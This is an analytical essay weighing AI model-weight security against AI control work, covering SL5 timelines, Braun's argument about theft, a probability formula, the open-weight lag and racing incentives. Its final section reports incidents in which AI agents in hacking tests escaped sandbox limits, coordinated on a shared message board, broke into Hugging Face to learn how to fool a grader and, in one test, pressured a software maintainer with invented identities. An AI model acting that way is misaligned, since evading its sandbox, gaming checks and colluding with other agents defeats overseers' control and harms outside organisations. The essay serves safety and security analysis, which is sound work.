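People who expect AGI soon have drawn opposite conclusions about very strong security. In the March 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put it among the more extreme actions to consider if powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called such actions "regretful", meaning people would regret them if AI took longer. Extreme security would make life miserable for a company's staff and slow its research, and the company might later abandon it in frustration. Clark thought ordinary investment in security was worthwhile on any timeline.

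Others think short timelines are a reason to give up on this kind of security. They would heavily discount any plan that needs several years of work, including any that relies on SL5-type protection if that is five or more years away. They would instead assume that China can steal the leading models.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Clark is worried about working under extreme security, which a company could impose fairly quickly in a crude form. The people who would discount it are thinking about the years needed to build the full version. To help with the rest of the disagreement, the table gives two AGI forecasts with invented probabilities, counted from October 2026.

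| Chance that AGI takes longer than | Medium forecast | Short forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 60% |
| 24 months | 68% | 30% |
| 30 months | 60% | 20% |
| 42 months | 45% | 10% |

Suppose SL5 takes 30 months to build. If work starts now, it will finish in April 2029, and under the medium forecast there is a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Starting a year later would move the finish to April 2030 and lower that chance to 45%.

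On the short forecast, the project has only a 20% chance of being ready in time even if it starts now, so it is worth a third of what it would be worth on the medium forecast. A year's delay lowers that chance to 10%. This is a loss of fewer percentage points than on the medium forecast, but it removes half of the project's remaining value rather than a quarter. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to spend less on SL5, but not to start it later.

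A 12-month project to reach a middle level, such as SL3 or SL4, is much more likely than the SL5 project to be ready before AGI arrives. Its chance is 84% on the medium forecast and 60% on the short one. On the short forecast, there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives within 30 months, which is always too soon for the SL5 project. The middle-level project is ready in half of those cases.

The middle level also protects against fewer attackers than SL5. Leaving cost aside, it is the better choice on the short forecast if it provides more than a third of SL5's protection, because it is three times as likely to be ready. On the medium forecast, it would have to provide more than about 71% (60 divided by 84).

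A company might be able to work on the middle level and SL5 at the same time. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before investing in the next, but if they need several levels within a few years, it suggests starting the slowest parts of the higher levels early, alongside the lower ones. A company that spends 12 months on the middle level and then begins a 30-month SL5 project finishes in month 42. If it starts both together, it finishes in month 30 and avoids the 15-point loss. This should be feasible if the first stages of SL5 are mostly chip negotiations, site plans and vetting, which don't need the engineers working on the middle level.

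Preparing SL5 without activating it also addresses much of Clark's concern. If AGI turns out to be distant, the company will have spent money, but its staff won't have worked under extreme restrictions for years. The early stages are cheap enough to come close to his no-regret actions. Spending tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites would be much harder to justify if the sites stood idle for a decade.

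The 15-point figure depends on the project taking 30 months whenever it starts. A company that waited a year would still finish in month 30, and lose nothing, if better AI labour cut the project to 18 months. That seems more plausible for software than for chips or buildings. The finished security also might not stop attackers. The experts RAND interviewed ranged from thinking SL3 measures were enough against every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If SL5 has an even chance of working, the delay lowers the chance of actual protection by 7.5 points. If SL3 is enough, companies need only the 12-month project.

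The slowest work also isn't necessarily the most urgent, because a long build time doesn't make a year's delay more harmful. On the medium forecast, delaying the 12-month project by a year lowers its chance of being ready from 84% to 68%, a loss of 16 points, which is slightly more than the loss for SL5. On the short forecast, the 12-month project loses 30 points and SL5 loses 10.

If a company could reliably tell a year in advance that AGI was coming, it could put off 12-month security projects, and control measures that take a few months, until then and lose nothing. SL5 takes longer than a year, so the company would have to start it before the warning came. The case for starting security first is strongest if people expect a clear warning of about a year. If they expect no warning, quick security projects and control work are at least as urgent as SL5.

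## The case that neither works without the other

A funder who ranks security against control has to assume that each does some good even while the other is weak. Some researchers doubt this. If a state steals a dangerous model, it can run the model without the developer's controls, and if the developer's own model is misaligned, keeping the weights secret doesn't make it safer to use. On this view, the benefits of the two kinds of work multiply rather than add, so a company that neglects one may get almost nothing from the other.

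### Braun's argument from theft

Braun (2024), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, made this argument about control in October 2024. Braun, an interpretability researcher, had often heard colleagues in AI safety say that securing models was important but didn't affect their own work. He gave five premises for thinking that it did:

1. Control work concerns models that deliberately try to undermine their developers.
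2. Such models will probably be very capable in general, and able to do serious harm if nobody takes countermeasures.
3. The leading state hacking organisations would spend heavily to steal these models, or to steal enough insights to rebuild them.
4. Once they have done so, control work won't stop the models from causing serious harm.
5. AI companies are not on track to withstand a high-priority operation of this kind in the coming years.

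Braun concludes that control will be useful in the coming years only if at least one of five conditions holds. The first is that scheming models aren't capable enough for states to make stealing them a priority. The second is that only developers that can stop a top state operation build such models, which rules out today's companies for several years. The third is that control research helps later, at a developer with better security, even if it does no direct good now. The fourth is that a theft alone does less damage than a theft and an escape together, though Braun thinks this matters much less if the model could threaten humanity's survival. The fifth is that the thieves control the model well and don't misuse it.

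Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise, since a thief leaves behind the monitoring and restrictions that make up most of control. According to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, most control research assumes that whoever runs an AI system has some interest in keeping control of it, which may not be true of a thief. The results of alignment training, by contrast, are stolen along with the weights, although anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and may undo them.

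The premises also apply only to models valuable enough for a state to mount a major operation to steal them. Control can prevent smaller harms from less valuable models, and agents can cause harm without being stolen, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Is theft always fatal?

Two commenters pointed out that the argument applies to much more than control. Braun agreed, and extended it to any safety method that takes substantial effort to operate after training, such as monitoring that relies on interpretability. Another commenter thought this was still too narrow, because even if a developer had aligned its model perfectly, a theft might soon lead to a war fought with AI, or competition might force the developer to build stronger models that it trusted less. Braun's argument is therefore mainly a reason to value security more, and a poor reason to move money from control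 to alignment.

The most detailed reply accepted that security might matter more than technical safety work done in advance, but disputed the fourth premise. Its author imagined China stealing a model and using it heavily. The original developer would still need to use its own copies without them causing disasters. The two countries might then agree to slow down, keep their copies from escaping, and use the time to have AI systems find a way to align their successors that is more reliable and takes fewer resources. China wouldn't have to be good at every part of control, as long as its copies didn't escape. If control took few enough resources and AI progress were slow enough, the developer might finish the important work even without an agreement.

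That is a lot to hope for, and the commenter called a world in which the model had already escaped "a dismal situation". But the scenario shows that control has aims that still matter after a theft, even if the weights are on a public download site. Developers would still want to get honest work from a model inclined to sabotage it, and to keep the model from gaining power inside the company.

Braun replied that he had probably underestimated how much control a developer needs to get useful work out of a scheming model. If so, a thief needs it too, and has a selfish reason to apply it. Braun didn't want to rely too heavily on this argument, and the commenter agreed that some thieves might not see that control was in their interest. Someone else suggested publishing control techniques and their code so that thieves could easily copy them. This seems easy to do, but it wouldn't help against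 a group that wanted to cause damage.

A similar dispute elsewhere on LessWrong concerned the claim that if the leading company can't keep critical models from careless actors, "approximately nothing else matters". One commenter thought this was overstated but agreed that securing weights was plausibly the most important work at the margin. The commenter argued that responsible developers who began with most of the world's computing power might keep most of the influence even while competing with rogue AIs, provided that safety measures didn't make them much less competitive and attack was not much easier than defence. Another commenter objected that several problems might each be enough to cause a disaster, in which case each would matter a great deal until someone solved them all.

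### What secrecy leaves undone

Suppose a company's security is perfect and no outsider ever obtains its model's weights. The model still writes code, runs experiments and helps train its successor. If it is misaligned, it could sabotage the successor or the company's safety work, and its faults might pass to the next generation. Isolation would make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, but a model that comes to run the company's research without supervision has little need to escape.

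Braun's longer 2025 essay explains why outsiders could also cause a catastrophe without stealing anything. A company can limit how much data leaves its network, but it can't limit incoming data in the same way because training needs so much of it. An attacker who can't steal the weights may therefore still be able to send in something harmful. If the model is already inclined to scheme, the attacker only has to disable the company's controls, and the model could then cause the catastrophe itself.

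Braun thinks an aligned model might be even more exposed to sabotage, since a company that trusts its model will probably have fewer controls around it. An attacker who changed the model's goals would then meet little further resistance. Braun infers that changing the goals would be fairly easy because people easily get around the training of current models. This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of a test. He expects states to be less interested in sabotage than in theft, but he thinks that once a company has reasonable security, sabotage would be so much easier than theft that people worried about rogue AI should worry about sabotage more.

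Tampering, like theft, makes security and control depend on each other. Security keeps attackers from tampering with the controls, and control limits the damage if they tamper with the model. This gives a company a reason to keep some controls even on a model it believes is aligned.

### Strict security and research access

Security can also hinder control work. Braun argues that people underestimate how much strict security would slow research, and that safety research might suffer more than other kinds. Safety researchers mostly test ideas on the most capable model available, because they don't yet have general theories of alignment to develop on paper. The approaches that look best on short timelines, including control, need wide access to that model, but every additional person or AI system with access is another possible source of leaks.

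Braun expects mostly everyday drawbacks. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. They couldn't take large amounts of data out of the secure network, in case it revealed too much about the weights, and this would be especially awkward for interpretability research. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. They also couldn't freely use the newest models as assistants, which would matter more as those models approach the level of human researchers. He still thinks companies should accept these drawbacks if they are building something that could do extreme harm.

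In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage agrees that security is burdensome, mainly because it slows people down. The leading companies were then only a few months apart. A company would never adopt a measure that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone might exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

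But Brundage thinks companies can avoid much of this if they concentrate on the weights. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, even among researchers. Customers already send questions to models, and sometimes train customised versions, through interfaces that don't expose the weights. He compares the weights to the secret keys that secure internet traffic. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. He proposes that governments and charities pay for free, well-documented software that lets a company's staff run and retrain models without direct access to the weights.

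Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains that researchers normally write programs that load a model's weights and run whatever calculations they like on them, so they can easily save a copy and move it elsewhere. If they ran their experiments through an interface like Tinker, a commercial service for training models, they would not need direct access to the weights.

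This kind of interface would suit a lot of control research, which often involves training a model and watching what it does. It would help less with interpretability, where researchers may want large amounts of data from inside the model. It also wouldn't restore the conversations between teams that strict secrecy prevents. Brundage expects that keeping research methods secret would do more harm than good in most cases, so he would protect only some of them. Security therefore conflicts much less with research if a company aims to protect its weights than if it aims to keep everything secret.

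### Rivals who build their own

Braun also considers what happens on a short timeline if the leading company is somehow safe from both theft and sabotage. He expects other groups in the West, and perhaps in China, to build AGI within a year of the leader anyway. He concludes that things can go well only if it is safe for many groups to have AGI, or if something stops the others during that year. Allowing them two years doesn't change his conclusion.

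He thinks that, short of a crippling world war, only strong intervention by the American government could stop them. The government might start its own project or join forces with one company, and prevent everyone else within its reach from advancing. Otherwise, he expects several poorly secured companies to have AGI, after which it would spread more widely and probably a catastrophe would follow. He advises companies to build the infrastructure for very tight security early, partly because it would make them more attractive partners for the government. On a longer timeline, one company might gain a large enough lead to buy out its competitors, and the government might have less to do.

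Braun gave such short timelines more than a 20% chance. He gave up to a 70% chance that companies would have at least 10,000 automated AI researchers before 2035, and thought the situation would be much the same in that case. These are personal estimates, and the claim about a one-year gap assumes that no company has a crucial secret that the others lack.

If he is right, perfect security at one company mainly gains time. Keeping a model secret also mainly gains time if an equivalent will soon be free to download. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects models with published weights to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if the leading company used it to make its own systems safe or to help others defend themselves.

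Braun also treats security as a matter of degree. The strongest states don't want terrorists to have AGI, so they might guard a stolen model and share it only with allies. A company that can stop everyone except those states still reduces the number of groups that could misuse its model or sabotage it.

### Multiplying the chances

A simple formula can show how much depends on what happens after a theft. Let c be the chance that control holds, so that the developer's own copies of the model cause no catastrophe. Let s be the chance that the weights stay safe, and let k be the chance that a stolen copy causes no catastrophe. The world avoids catastrophe if control holds and either nobody steals the weights or the stolen copy does no catastrophic harm:

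chance of safety = c × [s + (1 − s)k]

If k is 0, every theft is fatal and the formula reduces to c × s, so security and control are each worthless without the other. If k is 1, the formula reduces to c, and protecting the weights adds nothing.

For an example between these extremes, suppose c is 0.5 and s is 0.3. The table shows the overall chance of safety and how many percentage points it rises if one of the three chances rises by 10 points.

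| Chance that a stolen copy causes no catastrophe (k) | Chance of safety | Gain from 10 points of security (s) | Gain from 10 points of control (c) | Gain from 10 points of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.17 | 21% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 25.5% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |

When every theft is fatal, improving security helps more than improving control here, because security is the weaker of the two. Each point of security is multiplied by 0.5, while each point of control is multiplied by only 0.3. As k rises, a point of security adds less and a point of control adds more. They add the same amount when c(1 − k) = s + (1 − s)k, which gives k = (c − s) / (1 + c − s). With these numbers, that is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17.

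The crossover depends only on how far c exceeds s, and its lowest value is 0.5, when c is 1 and s is 0. So if a point of security and a point of control take the same resources, someone should prefer security only if they think that a stolen copy would more likely than not cause a catastrophe and that control is already more likely to succeed than security. Otherwise, they should prefer control.

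The last column shows preparation for a theft, such as stronger defences elsewhere in society. Preparation does more good than preventing theft whenever k is greater than s. One sceptic on LessWrong leaned towards preparation because they believed no company could protect a file in constant use from a top-priority state operation for two years.

The assumption of equal cost is doubtful. The commenter who thought security might matter more than technical safety work also thought security was notably harder to make progress on. Ladish was more hopeful in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, where he said the task didn't require solving any new fundamental scientific problems. With k at 0, security remains the better investment in this example if a point of it costs less than about 1.7 times as much as a point of control. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.28 times.

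The formula also treats c and s as independent, but the same attack might defeat both, and a company that is careful about one may be careful about the other. If k is 0 and the weights stay safe only when control also holds, the chance of safety is 30%, twice the figure in the table, but if the two never succeed together, the chance is zero.

Security work and control work may also affect each other. Suppose strict security adds 10 points to s but makes control research harder. If k is 0, the security is still worthwhile unless c falls by more than 12.5 points. If k is 0.6, a fall of about 2.6 points cancels the benefit. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that better security might also encourage countries to race to AGI, because winning is worth more if nobody can steal the winner's model. Its author calls this only one plausible effect. If it happened,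 developers would have less time for control.

The value of k also depends on how many thieves there are. If each thief independently has an 80% chance of causing no catastrophe, k is 0.8 for one thief, about 0.51 for three and about 0.13 for nine. Going from one thief to nine changes the example from strongly favouring control to slightly favouring security. Moderate security that stops most attackers could therefore be valuable even if the strongest state still gets in, which a formula with only one chance of theft doesn't capture.

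## How much safety comes from keeping model weights secret

The last section's k, the chance that a stolen copy causes no catastrophe, covers only what a thief does with the copy. After a theft, the developer also loses its lead time over the next developer. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argues that trillions of dollars of American investment in AI won't matter if China or anyone else can steal the weights or the most important research secrets. That argument is about national power, and a lead matters for safety only if the developer uses it to be more careful.

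### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a four-month lead can spend four months improving safety instead of capabilities and still be level with its nearest rival. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 proposal to slow AI down by treaty, comes with a rough alignment roadmap for a less favourable case, in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and has to act largely on its own. By default, the company would pause once its models could automate both AI research and safety research. An earlier pause would waste some of the lead, because weaker models can do less of the safety work. The company would also save a little of its lead for after the pause, when AI systems would manage the research and need time to proceed carefully. The roadmap doesn't claim that this is safe, and describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result.

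Poor security changes when the company should slow down. If China makes progress mainly by copying American models and research, American companies that slow down also slow China, so they lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early. The roadmap suggests that they might then go only as fast as China would go by default. American companies would have to coordinate, because any that refused to slow down would take the lead.

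An example with invented numbers shows what better security would add. Suppose American companies need 12 months to reach the point where the roadmap calls for a pause. A rival has stolen their latest models, so it starts level with them, but without further thefts it works at a third of their speed and needs 36 months to reach the same point. If the rival can steal every new model, the American companies can spread their 12 months of work over 36 months and stay level. If they secure their models, they can reach the pause point in month 12 and wait there until the rival arrives in month 36.

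The companies have 36 months whether their security is good or poor. Good security lets them spend 24 of those months with models that can do most of the safety research, instead of spending nearly all of the time with weaker ones. The more capable models are also more dangerous, so the companies would need control measures that work on them. If control isn't good enough, the slower route may be safer, and keeping the weights secret adds little safety.

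Both routes assume that Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks they do, and argues in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that slowing the United States would therefore slow China too. But public reports suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek competed with leading American models on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms. Some Chinese progress would therefore probably continue even if Chinese developers had nothing to copy.

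A company may also use its lead to get further ahead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much the people in charge are willing to do about misalignment. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% in the best situation to 75% in the worst, where almost nobody is working on the problem. Secrecy accounts for only part of that difference, but it provides much less safety in the worst situation because the company would not use the extra time for safety work.

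### How soon an equivalent becomes free

The gap between closed models, whose weights are private, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long secrecy remains useful.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag can look like four months or more than eight, depending on the measure.

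*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and related skills. In its tests, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's general index doesn't show the same narrowing, since an earlier Epoch estimate put the gap at three months.

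The true gap may be wider than Epoch AI's figure of four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's figure to nearly eight months. The post also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap look wider than it is. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly listed on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page, open models were about seven months behind.

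None of these figures directly measures how long a secret would last. They may be too low, because they mostly count from a closed model's release, and the developer may have used it internally for months before that. They may also be too high, because a rival may have a better model than the one it gives away. The gap between closed and open models also depends partly on how much open developers learn from closed models, so better secrecy might widen it.

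### A few months at a fast pace

Four months is a short time at the normal pace of AI research. The table shows what a developer could do with a four-month lead if its own models sped up research and no rival had anything similar. The last column uses the roadmap's rough assumption that AI speeds up safety research less than other AI research. If AI research goes 10 times faster, safety research goes about 4 times faster (10^0.6).

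| Speed of AI research | Progress in 4 months if the developer continues | Safety work in 4 months if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months' worth | 4 months' worth |
| 3 times normal | 12 months' worth | About 8 months' worth |
| 10 times normal | 40 months' worth | About 16 months' worth |

If a well-equipped rival steals the model at the start of the four months, its research speeds up too and the developer's lead disappears. At the normal pace of research, the developer loses four months of safety work it could have done before the rival caught up. At ten times that pace, it loses about 16 months' worth.

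But rivals might reach this point without stealing anything. If their own models also made research ten times faster, they could make four months of progress in about 12 days. A fast pace therefore makes secrecy much more valuable if only the leader has the models that speed up research, but much less valuable if several developers get them at nearly the same time.

How much a thief gains from stolen weights also depends on computing power. Astral Codex Ten observes that people who download an open model today can use it but can't improve it the way a leading company could. A model that automates AI research would partly remove this limit for a thief with enough computers. A criminal group with a few machines could still misuse the model but couldn't use it to overtake the developer.

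### Research secrets and distillation

A rival can catch up without obtaining the weights, for example by learning the developer's research secrets, which many employees may need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism, for instance, is a central idea behind modern language models, but it is simple and easy to pass on. Experts in the study thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

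On average, a few months of secrets are worth less than this might suggest. By the estimate cited earlier, better techniques halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned four months of secrets would need about 30% less computing power. But if research were going ten times faster, four months of secrets would contain 40 months of ordinary progress, and the rival would need 1/32 as much. These are averages, and a single breakthrough could be worth far more.

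Some secrets would also help people who can't train a large model. Techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap, so a small team could apply a leaked technique to an open model. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat securing weights as a foundation for protecting secrets.

Protecting secrets against the strongest states would severely restrict researchers' lives. At the highest level of security, they couldn't work on the secrets remotely, would face limits on travel, and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these secrets would be too burdensome. He is less worried about losing them because they are useful only to someone with computing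 hardware, which governments can regulate more easily than ideas.

The other way is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected through the developer's public service. In 2026, researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They hadn't proved it, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to questions from Axios, which reported the claim (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

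Brundage thinks it is hard to prevent distillation without making a product less useful, but he thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He had seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 was still worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some attackers will still want the original weights.

Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. If a company kept its best model for internal research, outsiders would not have that access. The models that matter most for automated research may therefore be the hardest to distill, although the research secrets behind them could still leak.

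### Racing, profits and power

Some people doubt that better security would make the world safer at all. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. On this view, each improvement in security moves the real world closer to the second case.

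For example, suppose being the only country with AGI is worth 100 units and losing is worth nothing, but theft of the weights leaves the two countries equal. If the weights have a 30% chance of staying secret, winning is worth 30 units more than losing. If that chance rises to 40%, the difference becomes 40 units, so the reward for winning the race grows by a third. The roadmap's advice about poor security partly supports this objection, because a country gains little by rushing ahead if its models leak immediately.

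*Hot Take* also points out a problem with its own argument. If theft destroyed the rewards of AI development, investors should already be staying away, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion while states could almost certainly steal its models. Perhaps investors don't expect a theft, or a few months of exclusive sales would be enough. A thief might also lack the computing power to serve the company's customers. Whatever the reason, small changes in security probably affect investment much less than the example implies.

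A related objection is that security protects profits, which companies spend on more AI development. In an online discussion of weight security, one commenter thought the profits lost to leaks might matter more than the harm from spreading the models. Another replied that anyone skilled enough to steal OpenAI's weights would be unlikely to post them publicly. If a state keeps its stolen copy private, customers still have to buy from OpenAI, and profits hardly change. The discussion also included a suggestion to tax AI heavily, which would reduce the incentive to develop it without putting a dangerous model in anyone else's hands.

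A stronger objection is that keeping weights secret could concentrate power. If one company or government has AGI and nobody can copy it, other people may be unable to resist what that company or government does. A theft would create a competitor, but most likely a foreign intelligence service with no obligation to share the model or use it well. Courts, legislatures and outside inspectors could limit that power without a theft, but only if they acted in time. The objection is therefore a good reason to pair strong security with outside oversight, but not to leave the weights exposed to criminals, who wouldn't make power any more accountable.

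### Keeping out some of the attackers

Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks companies can't protect AI from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with much of this reasoning. Attackers need to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he doesn't think security has to be perfect, and he would aim to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one.

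He wants it to be nearly impossible to move weights out of a data centre unless several people approve. Companies could use stricter settings for more sensitive models, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in. As evidence that this kind of effort can work, he notes that no terrorist has destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, even though governments keep such weapons ready for use. The comparison is a little too favourable, because someone can copy weights without the owner noticing, whereas a stolen bomb is visibly missing.

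His economic test also becomes harder to pass as research speeds up. If an equivalent model will be free in four months, a thief gains only a four-month head start. That may not justify a billion-dollar operation now, but it easily could if four months brought 40 months of progress at today's pace and the thief had the computers to use it.

As Braun argued, security that fails against the most capable states can still keep out weaker attackers, who would otherwise have a model without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks in one test. Smaller groups would eventually gain similar abilities from open models, but defenders could use the delay to fix software and prepare for new kinds of attack. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight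 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the shrinking gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time.

The Astral Codex Ten post argues that the short delay is not a major concern, because the first small AI-assisted attacks should alarm governments into acting before anyone can carry out a much larger one. It acknowledges one serious weakness in this argument, which is that biological attacks are so rare that AI might go from making them twice as effective to a thousand times as effective before anyone attempted one. The faster AI improves, the more likely this is, and the more useful it becomes to keep dangerous models away from small groups for even a few extra months.

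### Which timelines make secrecy more valuable

People who agree that secrecy has some value may still disagree about when it has the most. The table lists beliefs that imply secrecy is more valuable under one timeline than the other, leaving aside how likely each timeline is.

| Belief | Timeline on which secrecy gains value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals need a long time to turn stolen ideas into a finished model | Short | Stolen weights work immediately, while secrets may come too late |
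| Society can adapt to dangerous models if it has years to prepare | Short | Defenders will have had less time, so a delay helps more |
| Companies will spend even a small lead on safety | Short | A few months may be all the time available |
| Governments will eventually make companies use their lead for safety | Long | They need time to agree on rules and enforce them |
| One developer will pull well ahead of the rest | Long | A secure lead could pay for a longer pause |
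| Only very strong security makes much difference | Long | Companies need years to build it |

On long timelines, racing and open models both weaken the case for secrecy. Investors have time to respond to a larger prize by building data centres and funding new companies. Developers of open models also have many chances to catch up, so a company can't expect to preserve a four-month lead from 2026 until 2040 just by guarding its weights.

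The weights a company has today also matter less if automation is distant. If AI can automate its own research by the end of 2027, a model trained in the next year could be the one that does it, and the developer could lose its entire lead if that model were stolen. If automation takes until 2040, a stolen 2026 model will be long out of date by then. Protecting it would still prevent misuse in the meantime and give the company practice. But some breaches can outlast the value of the weights. A spy who joins the company in 2026 could still be working there when it trains a model that can automate AI research.

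## Whether the attackers are outsiders, insiders or the models themselves

The LessWrong argument for putting control first on a short timeline includes the prediction that models will cause serious trouble before hostile people learn to tamper with them. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide a partial check on this prediction. AI agents broke into outside organisations several times, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. Over the same period, people used AI for espionage and crime, and American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of copying their models.

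### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each requires an agent (a model working on its own over many steps) to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and broke into Hugging Face's servers and part of OpenAI's own research network. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

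Three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

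Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automatic grader, which they believed would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. The first accounts said the agents wanted the answers to their exercises, and Fortune (2026) was still describing the attack that way in late July. But within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

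OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. The agents also rarely gave up, even on exercises that seemed impossible. Of the exercises they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. They picked up goals from one another too. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A few agents read the board and declined to take part.

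OpenAI already had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had other chances to notice. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and one team saw some of the activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message board. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

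### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, where a run is one attempt at an exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests. The models mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

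The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but says three isolated cases can't establish it.

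AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

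Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. The reviews counted different things under very different conditions, so neither figure is a good guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

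In May, Google had a similar problem when its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The test included an invented company with the same name as a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta has also disclosed a case linked to Irregular. Meta said its model had neither escaped from a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

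| Tester | Main outside targets | How the agents reached the internet | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | They broke through the restrictions | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
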